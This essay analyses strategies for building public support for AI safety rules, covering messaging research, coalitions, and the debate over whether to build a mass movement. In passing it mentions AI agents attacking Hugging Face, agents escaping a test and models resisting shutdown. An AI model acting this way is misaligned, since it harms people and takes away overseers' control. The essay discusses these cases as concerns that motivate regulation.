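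The tendency to underestimate how fast AI will improve can't explain why messages about jobs do better than messages about extinction, because someone with that bias should also underestimate how many jobs AI will take. Most Americans also say, without having done any mathematics, that AI is advancing too quickly.

The remaining barrier is that people find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves (the self-reference effect), and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* have made the idea familiar, but Trippenbach and colleagues think they have also made it seem like something that happens only in films.

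Trippenbach and colleagues propose two methods, both based on the same research. The first is to use vivid examples. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of a case, a habit called the availability heuristic, so one well-reported death can make AI seem more dangerous than any statistic could. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the public may then overestimate how common such deaths are, which is one reason critics call the approach manipulative.

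The other way to win support is to appeal to concerns in people's own lives. Any parent can imagine losing a child, and many workers can imagine a manager replacing them with software. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs talked about respect as well as pay. But they rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So a message can matter a great deal to people without leading them to write to a legislator.

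### Do people avoid warnings about death?

Psychologists usually test terror management theory by asking some people to write about their own death and others to write about something merely unpleasant, such as dental pain. Everyone then does an unrelated task for a few minutes before rating an essay that criticises their country. If the theory is right, the people who wrote about death should like the essay less. Hundreds of published studies report effects of this kind.

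Larger and more careful studies have often failed to find effects from reminding people of death. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) repeated one of the classic experiments in 21 laboratories with 2,220 people and did not reproduce the result, with or without help from the original researchers. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failures, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States.

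*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the case of AI. Some of the 203 participants wrote about all human life suddenly ending, and they responded no differently from those who wrote about dental pain. People who wrote about their own death rated the critical essay 3.55 on average on a seven-point scale, against 3.56 for everyone else. One follow-up analysis that took age into account did find harsher ratings after the end-of-the-world task than after the own-death task, but the result was barely statistically significant and came from one of many such analyses. Only 47 people wrote about the end of the world, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

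Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested the claim about avoidance more directly. Across 22 laboratories, 3,447 students wrote about death or dental pain. Some then made words from a jumble of letters, and others completed word fragments such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". In the fragment task, those who had written about death produced slightly more death-related words, an average difference of 0.17 out of a possible six. The effect was stronger immediately after the writing than after a delay. The theory's supporters have argued that people at first push thoughts of death out of their minds, so Rife and colleagues count their result as evidence against that kind of suppression.

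*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of more than 600 studies, concludes that some of the effects the theory predicts are probably real and many may be spurious. It advises researchers to assume a correlation of 0.18 between a reminder of death and the response, which would account for about 3% of the variation between people. An influential earlier analysis had put the correlation at 0.35, which would account for about 12%.

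The evidence for the first barrier is therefore weak, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that their use of the theory is "inferential", since nobody had tested it on messages about AI. But the failed experiments don't show that extinction warnings work, because they mostly measured people's attitudes to their own country, not their willingness to sign a petition against superintelligence. Even if the theory is true, the warnings may not have the effect that Trippenbach and colleagues fear. A reminder of death should make people cling to what they already believe, and many already believe that billionaires are forcing AI on them. Direct evidence is scarce. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard, notes that little research has examined whether people change their minds after hearing the arguments.

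### The lesson of *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States and the suffering of survivors in Kansas. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among films that mobilised the public, but it is an awkward example for them because it was an extended reminder of death. About 100 million people watched it, more than half the adults in the country, according to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012). Psychologists and doctors prepared for many distressed viewers, but the telephone hotlines received few calls. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), a survey of parents the following night, found that the film was not very upsetting overall.

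It is less clear whether the film mobilised anyone. For *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), researchers telephoned random samples of Americans just before and just after the broadcast. They found no transformation in people's views of nuclear weapons. The one surprising change was a rise in support for President Reagan, whose policies the film's admirers hoped it would discredit. The researchers also looked at messages to Congress, the White House and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement. Overpeck describes two families who had already taken opposite sides. The one that supported nuclear deterrence dismissed the film as propaganda, and the other thought it would wake people up.

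Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, argue that polls about policy missed much of the film's effect. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. The film and the controversy around it had changed how much nuclear war was on people's minds, even among those who hadn't watched. People felt less able to do anything about the danger, and fewer wanted to survive a war. Yet more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activity, especially those who had seen the film. The findings of Crossen and colleagues suggest that intentions are weak evidence of action, but if a reminder of death made people stop listening, we would not expect more of them to intend to act.

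The film may have had its greatest effect on Reagan, who saw it before the public did and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in an article also titled *The Day After*, credits the film with helping to change American policy. Overpeck sees no immediate change, since Reagan still sent new missiles to Europe and sped up research on a shield against Soviet missiles. If Craig is right, the film is a better precedent for ControlAI's briefings of politicians than for a campaign aimed at the public.

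A larger problem for Trippenbach and colleagues is that a mass movement against nuclear weapons existed before the film. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York in June 1982, and polls that year found that as many as eight in ten Americans favoured freezing nuclear arsenals. Fear of annihilation can evidently move large numbers of people to protest. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

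This is a good reply, but it drops the first barrier and relies entirely on the third. If people can face the thought of mass death once they have something real to connect it to, extinction warnings should become more effective as AI causes frightening events of its own. Campaigners had few such events to point to in 2025. Since July 2026 they have been able to cite the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of AI agents, although it injured nobody and is much harder to picture than a burning city.

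### A division of labour

Starting from everyday concerns has practical appeal because voters never need to understand how many calculations make a frontier model. The entrepreneur who supports this approach wants the public to make the issue impossible for politicians to ignore, by writing letters, answering government consultations and questioning candidates. Experts would then turn that pressure into rules that work. Drafting a law takes skill, and the entrepreneur cites a recent British AI bill whose loose, emotive definitions did not survive expert scrutiny. Campaigners and experts would stay in constant contact, so that campaigners know which rules are achievable and experts know which harms people currently care about.

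Politicians decide how to respond to the public's concerns, and their response may leave out the technical rules that experts want. Suppose thousands of parents demand protection from dangerous chatbots, and experts draft a bill requiring outside testing of every frontier model. A legislator could pass an age limit instead and tell the parents they have won. The parents would have no reason to object, because nobody told them about frontier models, and the experts would have no voters of their own to press for the testing bill.

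So the public would need to know enough to recognise a weak law. The entrepreneur hopes that people will learn as they go, and that a parent who starts by worrying about AI companions will come to see that companies can't make any of these systems reliably safe. Some people won't reach that conclusion. One reader of the proposal called extinction risk massively overblown and refused to join a movement devoted to it, but would gladly join one against the harms already visible. That reader would help a campaign about chatbots, but might well leave if it turned to superintelligence.

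### Everyday worries as a way in

Transformer describes these worries as a possible "gateway" to concern about the larger danger. Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions with the left for the advocacy group Humans First, says that people talk about jobs and children because those are what they feel now. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," McCoy adds, referring to the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, says that campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach their destination. Transformer gives the example of a family in Ohio whose members each have a different reason to listen. The father worries about AI at work, a data centre is going up behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT.

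The article argues that everyday worries about AI are connected to the catastrophic one. Workers who lose their jobs to AI lose some of their bargaining power, and if this happened throughout the economy, people might gradually lose their influence over it, which specialists call "gradual disempowerment". A campaigner who starts with jobs can therefore move to the catastrophic risk without changing the subject, because it is a larger version of the same concern.

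McCoy makes a broader connection, calling lost jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of an unaccountable group of billionaires gathering too much power. This is a less convincing route to technical rules, because a government could tax the billionaires, break up their companies or take them into public ownership, and the engineers would still not know how to control a superintelligence. The two problems overlap, since many safety specialists blame competition for making companies reckless. But a voter who accepts McCoy's diagnosis might reasonably think that new owners would be enough.

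Anton Leicht has a related worry, that a movement which takes up everyone's concerns will drop extinction risk from its demands. Transformer responds that extinction already comes last among the public's concerns about AI, so campaigners may have little to lose.

### From a child's chatbot to frontier testing

Trippenbach and colleagues say that campaigners must deliberately link everyday harms to structural rules, and suggest chatbot suicides as a starting point for mandatory testing. A message along those lines, with an imaginary teenager, might read:

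> A teenager tells a chatbot that he wants to die, and it keeps him talking instead of sending him to someone who can help. Nobody outside the company had checked how it would treat a child in danger. We don't let drug companies decide for themselves whether their medicines are safe, and we shouldn't let AI companies decide that about their products either. The same companies are building much more powerful AI, which could escape their control or help criminals make weapons. The law should require this AI to pass independent tests before its release.

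The opening is sound if a real case fits it. Outside testers could pose as distressed teenagers, hold long conversations with the chatbot and record when its safeguards fail. The comparison with medicines is less exact, because a chatbot has far more uses than the few a medicine is approved for. But most people would accept that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product.

**The weakest step in the argument is from the teenager's chatbot to the "much more powerful AI".** The two involve different dangers and need different tests. A model could respond perfectly to every unhappy teenager and still help someone make a biological weapon. The law might also not apply to the same systems. A companion chatbot can run on a model too small to count as a frontier model, and a company may use its most advanced model only internally, where no child will talk to it.

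Legislators can easily separate the two subjects. In 2025 California passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, separately from SB 53. A politician persuaded by the first half of the message could in good conscience vote for the FRONTIER Act, which would leave state protections for minors in place but not new audit rules.

A campaigner could strengthen the weak step with evidence, such as the attack on Hugging Face, that gives people a separate reason to fear the more powerful systems. But the message would then be a warning about losing control of AI, similar to what ControlAI tells politicians, and the teenager would mainly be there to make people listen.

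A different technical rule, such as a duty to report serious incidents, might work better. It could cover both a chatbot that encouraged a suicide and a group of AI agents that escaped from a test, and a parent can see why the state should know about each. A parent couldn't learn how a chatbot will treat their child from a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons.

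## Joining a broad alliance against the AI companies

A campaigner who opens with a story about a teenager and a chatbot is using parents' worries to win support. In an alliance, parents take part themselves through their own organisations, make their own demands, and can leave if those demands aren't met. Supporters of the third approach accept this because they want a movement large enough to beat the AI companies.

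### The case for joining forces

The companies can outspend any single opponent. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Quiet work by experts has also produced results that were easy to undo. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set transparency rules for AI developers, but few voters had any reason to miss the order when President Trump rescinded it.

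Public hostility to AI could give technical safety rules more defenders. One essayist, who favours using this hostility despite disliking some of the arguments that come with it, describes three ways it could slow unsafe development.

Public hostility to an industry makes it easier for people with leverage over it to use that leverage. In the early twentieth century, American journalists exposed the conduct of the big industrial trusts because they knew readers resented the trusts. The exposés increased that resentment, which helped President Theodore Roosevelt break up the trusts. Employees who are thinking of leaking a document or resigning in protest also consider how the public will receive them. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic over safety fears in 2026, found politicians on both the left and the right eager to share a stage with him.

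Hostility also pushes companies to make promises. Oil companies spent millions in the 1990s to look green, and ExxonMobil, after years of resistance, published reports on climate risk in 2018 under pressure from investors. The essayist admits that much of this was public relations, but argues that the alternative was no change, and that activists and regulators can use a company's promises against it. This is too generous to the oil companies, because without their reassurances the public might have stayed angry.

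Above all, the essayist thinks public opinion can slow or stop what companies and governments do. Opposition helped stop the Keystone XL oil pipeline and Trump's attempt to repeal Obamacare. San Francisco and Boston banned facial recognition. If AI companies expect any city council or attorney general to act against them after a mistake, they may spend more on safety, or at least on their image.

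An alliance that can only block new measures is of limited use to people who want technical rules, because somebody has to draft an audit law, pass it and hire staff to enforce it. But it could protect existing rules. An angry public might stop a federal bill that preempts state AI laws, even if most of the bill's opponents had never heard of frontier models, and California's SB 53 would then survive.

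### The feud between AI ethics and AI safety

For years the people most worried about AI spent much of their energy attacking each other. Arnold and Toner (2024) call the two camps "doomers" and "ethicists" in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*. The ethicists worked on harms AI was already causing, such as surveillance and miserable conditions for the workers who prepare its data. Some of them dismissed extinction risk as hype, or as a trick companies used to distract people from those harms. Many doomers thought present harms were trivial compared with the end of humanity.

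Politics widened the gap between the ethicists and the doomers. The ethicists' concerns about labour, race and the environment were familiar on the left, whereas many doomers had more in common with libertarians in the technology industry or with national security hawks. Their opponents grouped the two together. A manifesto popular among Silicon Valley investors listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" under the heading "The Enemy".

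Arnold and Toner, both at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looked for policies that each camp could support for its own reasons. They found six:

- more AI expertise in government
- better methods of measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are
- independent audits
- a public system for tracking incidents, with powers to investigate
- duties to disclose such things as training data and the results of internal tests
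- clear legal liability for harm

One proposal would let federal agencies buy certain AI systems only if an independent auditor had certified them. A new public body could supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that check companies' accounts.

The best argument for an alliance is that its members need the same legal right to look inside AI companies, whatever they believe about extinction. An auditor checking hiring software for racial bias needs that access, and so does one checking whether a model resists being switched off. It is harder to decide which companies the law should cover. A biased hiring system may fall far below SB 53's computing threshold, but a bill that covered such systems as well as frontier models would affect many more businesses and so face much more opposition.

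The wider public that an alliance would recruit also includes many people who dislike AI and still believe that companies invented the danger of superintelligence to make their products sound impressive. They might join a protest against a data centre, but they have no reason to support tests for dangers they consider imaginary.

One critic of the essayist's plan fears that such people would also drive others away. The critic says most members of the main online forum for accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, joined because ill-informed attacks on AI annoyed them. That forum had only about 13,000 members when the critic wrote, so the effect can't be very large.

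### The pro-human principles

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, has tried to build a broad alliance. It brought unions, faith groups, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners to workshops and then to a meeting in New Orleans, where they agreed on 33 principles. The institute published them in March 2026 as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

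Hardin (2026) lists the declaration's early endorsers in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. They rarely appear together, and include Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first White House; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; Ralph Nader; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. By December, 908 people and 313 organisations had endorsed the declaration. One of them was Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft's AI division, so the alliance has at least one supporter inside the companies it wants to restrain.

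Some of the principles go much further than SB 53. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Independent reviewers would examine highly autonomous systems before anyone built them, and could forbid them. Powerful systems would need an off-switch. Chatbots, "like drugs", would have to pass tests before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts.

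Other principles have little to do with technical safety. AI should never become a legal person, and it should not replace family, friendship or faith communities. Companies should label content people could mistake for human work. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm, or for certain products aimed at children, should face criminal penalties.

The 33 principles leave out several of the most popular complaints about AI. None mentions data centres, electricity bills or copyright, and none promises workers the right to bargain over AI. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, therefore endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles and attached eight policies of its own, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research and development.

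The federation's institute also wants policymakers to recognise AI's limits and reject the idea that its adoption is inevitable. Safety advocates who fear superintelligence hold almost the opposite view of AI's future abilities. The two groups can still campaign together for a while, since neither wants employers to install AI everywhere as quickly as possible.

In polling on the principles, 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. This result is not very informative, because hardly anyone argues for the opposite. The campaign also publishes a more useful survey of 1,004 likely voters alongside the declaration, in which 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. But even this wording makes it easy to agree, since it leaves out the possible downsides of a ban.

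The institute also announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, including Iowa and Michigan. Dawn (2026) reported that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House still saw the institute's work, despite its mixture of partners, as doomerism that would slow innovation and help China.

### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026 the institute held an all-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people attended. The organisers wanted Congress to move faster, and the timing was good because leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for slower AI development themselves (NPR, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*, 2026).

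Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, interviewed some of the speakers beforehand. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, wanted elected officials to make safety "as important as innovation". As an example of a solution, she pointed to an agreement in which Microsoft promised teachers' unions not to train AI on students' data and to tell teachers more about the technology. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children from both AI and social media.

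The programme also included the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Coxon was there to speak for industry insiders. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had recently lost a congressional primary in which AI safety was the central issue.

Senator Bernie Sanders began by warning that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. He said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. The following week, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders also wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI, and he told the heads of AI companies to stop funding super PACs against candidates who favour regulation.

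Bannon spoke next and attacked the same "oligarchs", but he said Congress would take too long and "this is going to have to be executive action." He also wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home, as Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*.

The two men could agree on an enemy, but they would need different things from the government. An executive order is quick, but the next president can cancel it, as Trump did with Biden's. A law lasts longer but has to pass both houses of Congress. In September neither looked likely. Trump had called the industry's warnings exaggerated two days earlier, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thought companies should police safety themselves.

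The disagreement over China is harder to settle, because a treaty needs China's cooperation and Bannon wants to isolate it. The two policies can coexist up to a point, since the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting exports to it. A movement built on dislike of AI may also have little appeal in China, where 80% of respondents to a 2024 Ipsos survey were excited about products that use AI, compared with 34% in the United States.

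The day after the assembly, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI. House Republican leaders responded to the public's mood with a smaller step, planning a vote that week on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to shield households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres.

### What each partner would settle for

An alliance can break up when one member wins, because the winner has less reason to keep fighting for the others. The table compares what each partner would accept as victory and which rule it could support, both inferred from its demands.

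| Partner | What it wants | What it might accept as victory | A technical rule it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | Jobs, bargaining rights and a say in how employers use AI | Union contracts or workplace laws that limit automation | Incident reports that cover harm at work, with protection for employees who speak up |
| Child-safety groups | Chatbots that don't manipulate children or encourage self-harm | Age limits, a children's online safety law or damages from a company | Independent testing before release |
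| Data centre opponents | No site nearby, and no rise in power bills | A cancelled project, a moratorium or protected electricity prices | A register of large computing sites and their biggest customers |
| Religious conservatives | Protection for family, faith and the special status of human beings | A ban on legal personhood for AI and limits on AI companions | Tests that people can override a system and shut it down |
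| Artists | Consent and payment when companies use their work | A licensing deal or a win in a copyright case | Disclosure of training data |
| Safety advocates | No loss of human control and no AI-assisted catastrophe | Binding tests and audits, or for some only a ban on superintelligence | All of these, above all audits of frontier developers |

Every partner in the alliance except the safety advocates could get what it wants without any new duties on frontier developers. A studio could pay its actors and a utility could freeze its prices while an AI company still trained a dangerous model in secret. The partners also want different rules. Artists need to know which books a company copied, but that information helps an auditor only a little in judging whether a model could escape its developer's control.

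Incident reporting comes closest to a demand the whole alliance could share. It could help parents and safety specialists, and unions could use it to learn about injuries and unfair dismissals. People fighting a data centre would gain least from it, and they are currently among the angriest members of the alliance.

Partners can also help by refusing separate deals. Garcia told Curi that bereaved parents would not accept a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act in exchange for a bad AI law. "We don't trade lives," she said. The FRONTIER Act shows that such a trade is a real possibility. If parents' groups refuse such offers, they will be defending technical rules they never asked for. Nobody knows yet whether they would turn down a very generous offer.

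### The statement against Anthropic

Opposition to a single company can unite people who agree on even less. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." They accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its own safety pledges.

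Nate Soares signed the MisAnthropic Statement, along with the founder of ControlAI and the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. So did Rumman Chowdhury, known for work on AI ethics, and the heads of the Authors Guild and other groups that defend writers and musicians. Émile Torres, one of the fiercest critics of the ideas behind AI safety, signed despite the old feud between ethicists and doomers. More surprisingly, so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement "e/acc" under the name Beff Jezos. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything", as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*.

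Soares set out his own reasons the next day, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. The leaders of AI companies admit there is a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, but say they can't stop the race and can run it more safely than their rivals. Soares isn't sure what the right choice is in that position, but he is certain that anyone who takes on the job must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He thinks Anthropic hasn't done so.

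Verdon, an accelerationist, is unlikely to share that complaint, since he wants the race to go faster. But both men could agree with the statement's wording. It accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which could mean that the company asked for rules to burden its competitors, or that it weakened rules that would have burdened Anthropic itself. The Center for AI Safety made the second charge in its announcement. Signatories could therefore accept the accusation whether they think Anthropic wants too much regulation or too little.

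The statement does not name any law that its signatories want. It drew more than 1,000 signatures within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*), but it did not visibly frighten investors, who paid more than $81 billion for Anthropic's shares, a record for an initial public offering.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He also said that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The release pause does little to answer the signatories' main charge, because a company can use AI to build better AI without releasing anything. The training delay is more relevant, though short. Amodei said that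 no incident had prompted these decisions, and there is no evidence that the statement did.

If safety advocates tell the public that Anthropic, the company most associated with safety, is a fraud, they will also find it harder to bargain with AI companies over technical rules. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped to create it.

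### One word with several meanings

Some people in AI safety would call these coalitions *conflationary alliances*, in which members unite behind one word that they understand differently. The alliance works as long as nobody has to define the word.

"Pro-human" can mean different things to different members of the alliance. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, uses the term to oppose a "transhumanist project" that would supplant people and their families. The AFL-CIO's technology institute considers work essential to human dignity. Safety advocates mostly want people to stay alive and in charge.

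Suppose a company built an AI that always obeyed the people responsible for it, never deceived anyone and did half of the world's paid work. Many safety specialists would think the company had solved the hardest problem. The unions would consider it a disaster, and Toscano might ask what had become of the families who had lived on the wages from that work. All of them could sincerely call themselves pro-human, but they would disagree about whether to allow the AI.

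"Safety" also means different things to different people. Weingarten's example of it was an agreement about students' data. Garcia means that a chatbot won't help a child to die, and Soares means that a superintelligence won't kill everyone. A legislator who promises voters "AI safety" can choose whichever of these is easiest to deliver.

Vague language is still useful because it brought Sanders and Bannon into one room, which a draft bill on model audits would not have done. Most large movements also contain people with different aims. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement copes with its differences because everyone in it agrees on an overall goal, to slow and reverse global warming. Hollywood writers, opponents of a local data centre and researchers who worry about superintelligence have no such shared goal. Rogers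 thinks they might find one if they met regularly. The New Orleans meeting was an attempt to find a shared goal, but it ended with 33 goals.

Others doubt that more meetings would help. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects that passionate people who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm any joint movement. Anton Leicht fears that larger causes would take it over.

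How much allies' motives matter depends on which rules would be enough. If incident reports and audits would make AI much safer, a legislator's vote for them counts the same whether it comes from fear of extinction or anger about chatbots, so allies with other motives are welcome. One sceptic of broad alliances thinks, like Yudkowsky and Soares, that only drastic measures would help, and that working on other harms takes time away from explaining superintelligence. On this view, an alliance would be worth joining only if someone had already designed an effective and politically possible policy that just needed more votes.

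Campaigners can reduce the confusion by building an alliance around a policy. PauseAI's American branch admits people with any worry about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions. The Big Ask won Britain's climate law in much the same way. A coalition for technical rules could form around a bill on incident reporting. It would probably lose the people who only want to stop a data centre, and perhaps Bannon too. But a teachers' union and a safety researcher could both read the bill before signing up.

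## Relying on experts, narrow campaigns and bargains with industry

A coalition built around one bill would still need a large public campaign behind it. In his 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht advises safety advocates not to organise such a campaign. He thinks genuine public hostility to AI already helps technical rules, and he partly credits it for the Senate's 99–1 vote that year against a freeze on state AI laws. But he opposes safety groups and their donors deliberately building a mass following. He wants experts to keep advising governments, with help from smaller groups that speak for particular people.

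### The case against building a movement

Leicht's argument has five premises, each with a consequence for safety advocates:

1. The most useful rules keep changing because AI keeps changing. Chinese models catch up, for example, or companies shift computation from training a model to running it. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, it would now be defending an unworkable demand. Advocates therefore need to be able to revise their requests quickly.
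2. Popular movements hold on to fixed demands. Supporters measure success by those demands, and many see a change as betrayal. A safety movement would therefore tend to split or keep campaigning for outdated rules.
3. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could count deaths. Leaders of a safety movement couldn't show supporters that a new demand was working, and they might celebrate the wrong things, such as a company keeping its most dangerous model for internal use.
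4. Neighbouring causes are more attractive. People organise more readily around jobs, the environment or anger at technology companies, so these causes would gradually take over the movement's aims, which is known as capture. Legislators could then satisfy the movement with laws that do little about catastrophic risk.
5. Sponsored support is poor evidence of public feeling. A politician who hears from 5,000 activists cares less about their votes than about the many other voters who may agree with them. If donors recruited the activists, the politician learns much less. Opponents could also accuse the movement of astroturfing, or passing off a funded campaign as a spontaneous one, and use the accusation to dismiss genuine hostility to AI as well.

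Capture is the most serious problem. A movement that stayed committed to technical rules could survive an outdated threshold or an embarrassing donor. Fixed demands and invisible progress matter mostly because they make capture harder to resist. Supporters can easily tell whether a data centre has closed, but not whether extinction is becoming less likely.

In September 2026, Congress showed how easily legislators can act on a related cause, the cost of powering data centres. On 16 September the House passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need. The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One of them would require incident reports and outside audits.

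### How the premises hold up

Useful requests have changed less than Leicht expected. Arnold and Toner already proposed audits, incident tracking and disclosure of test results in 2024. California required transparency and incident reports in 2025, Illinois added audits in 2026, and the main federal bills of 2026 contain all of these. Charlie Bullock (2026) notes in the legal analysis *Congress Should Do Something* that one of those bills copies some of the transparency provisions in California's SB 53 almost word for word. A movement could demand audits and leave numerical thresholds, which go out of date, to experts.

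Leicht has a partial answer, because he also thinks modest requests such as transparency are too dull to rally a movement. A ban on superintelligence is more exciting and would stay current longer, but it is a much larger demand than the technical rules most specialists ask for.

Leicht cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union as evidence that movements can't change their demands. The campaign united people with very different reasons around one policy, and the UK Independence Party did badly after the campaign won. A reader replied on Leicht's blog that the same coalition had reassembled within a decade, under the same leader and for similar reasons, by claiming that elites had thwarted Brexit. The reader could imagine a movement to pause AI that similarly kept raising its demands and blamed "AI elites" for every failure.

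The reader is right that a coalition can survive a change of demands. But the Brexit coalition found new demands to fit the same grievances, whereas a safety movement would have to change its demands whenever the technical evidence changed. The reader also accepted that growing demands seldom make good policy, so the Brexit example weakens Leicht's premise more than his conclusion.

The freeze campaign of the 1980s could count warheads, even though the risk of nuclear war was also invisible. AI campaigners could count serious incidents or failed audits. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California already compares the number of incidents the company allegedly admitted with the much smaller number it had disclosed. A better reporting law would raise the number of known incidents even if companies were becoming safer, so campaigners would need to interpret the figures carefully.

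Staying out of mass politics doesn't prevent capture either. Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon and the opponents of data centres can organise people without AI safety donors, and Leicht himself expects AI to become a bigger political issue whatever safety advocates do. If a movement against AI will exist anyway, safety advocates have to decide whether to seek influence inside it. Leicht doubts they would get much, for reasons that later led him to propose a deal with the industry.

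John Sherman, who explains extinction risk to the public for a living, objected to the whole approach. He told Leicht that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who hears about a threat to everyone's children. He also asked whether any mass movement had ever succeeded "without the 'mass' part". Leicht answered that he welcomed anyone who wanted to take part and opposed only the strategic "building and incubating" of popular engagement. He added that if the public is as ready to act as Sherman believes, nobody needs to build a movement.

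That reply overstates the difference between natural and organised support. The people who wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask could still mean what they wrote, even though Friends of the Earth organised the campaign. A fairer test for astroturfing is whether supporters understand what they are supporting and know who is paying for the campaign.

The AI industry has given politicians some plainer examples. Build American AI, an industry campaign, advertises a list of more than 500,000 supporters. According to Transformer, the campaign spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit them, or about a dollar a name. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC network, was also caught running false accounts on Twitter. One posed as an anti-AI activist and posted violent rhetoric. The network's nonprofit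 arm called the accounts "parody meme accounts run by an outside vendor".

Leicht is right that safety groups attract the same suspicion. He reports that senior officials in the Trump administration already track the money behind safety advocacy and readily dismiss advice they can link to its major donors. He also fears that a movement's most extreme members would discredit the experts. But by late 2026 politicians could judge the public's mood from polls and an election, so they depended less on protest turnout.

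### Groups that speak for someone in particular

Leicht would prefer a mix of small organisations that each represent one group's convictions about AI. Workers could campaign on automation and artists on copyright. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress on legislation against child sexual abuse material. An organisation with one narrow aim is harder to capture, and a scandal in one does less damage to the rest. The organisations can still work together on particular campaigns.

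Encode also co-sponsored SB 53, so a group with its own constituency can help pass a technical rule. Encode's narrow base did not protect it from accusations about its backers. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and other nonprofit critics, looking for links to Elon Musk, but found none. OpenAI's own head of mission alignment said the subpoena "doesn't seem great".

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, an essay from later that year, Leicht raises a more serious problem for his own alternative. He argues that an organisation worried about jobs has no good reason to support a law on frontier risks when it could get a law that deals only with jobs. If so, a union or an artists' group will not add much support to a campaign for audits, and Encode looks like an exception.

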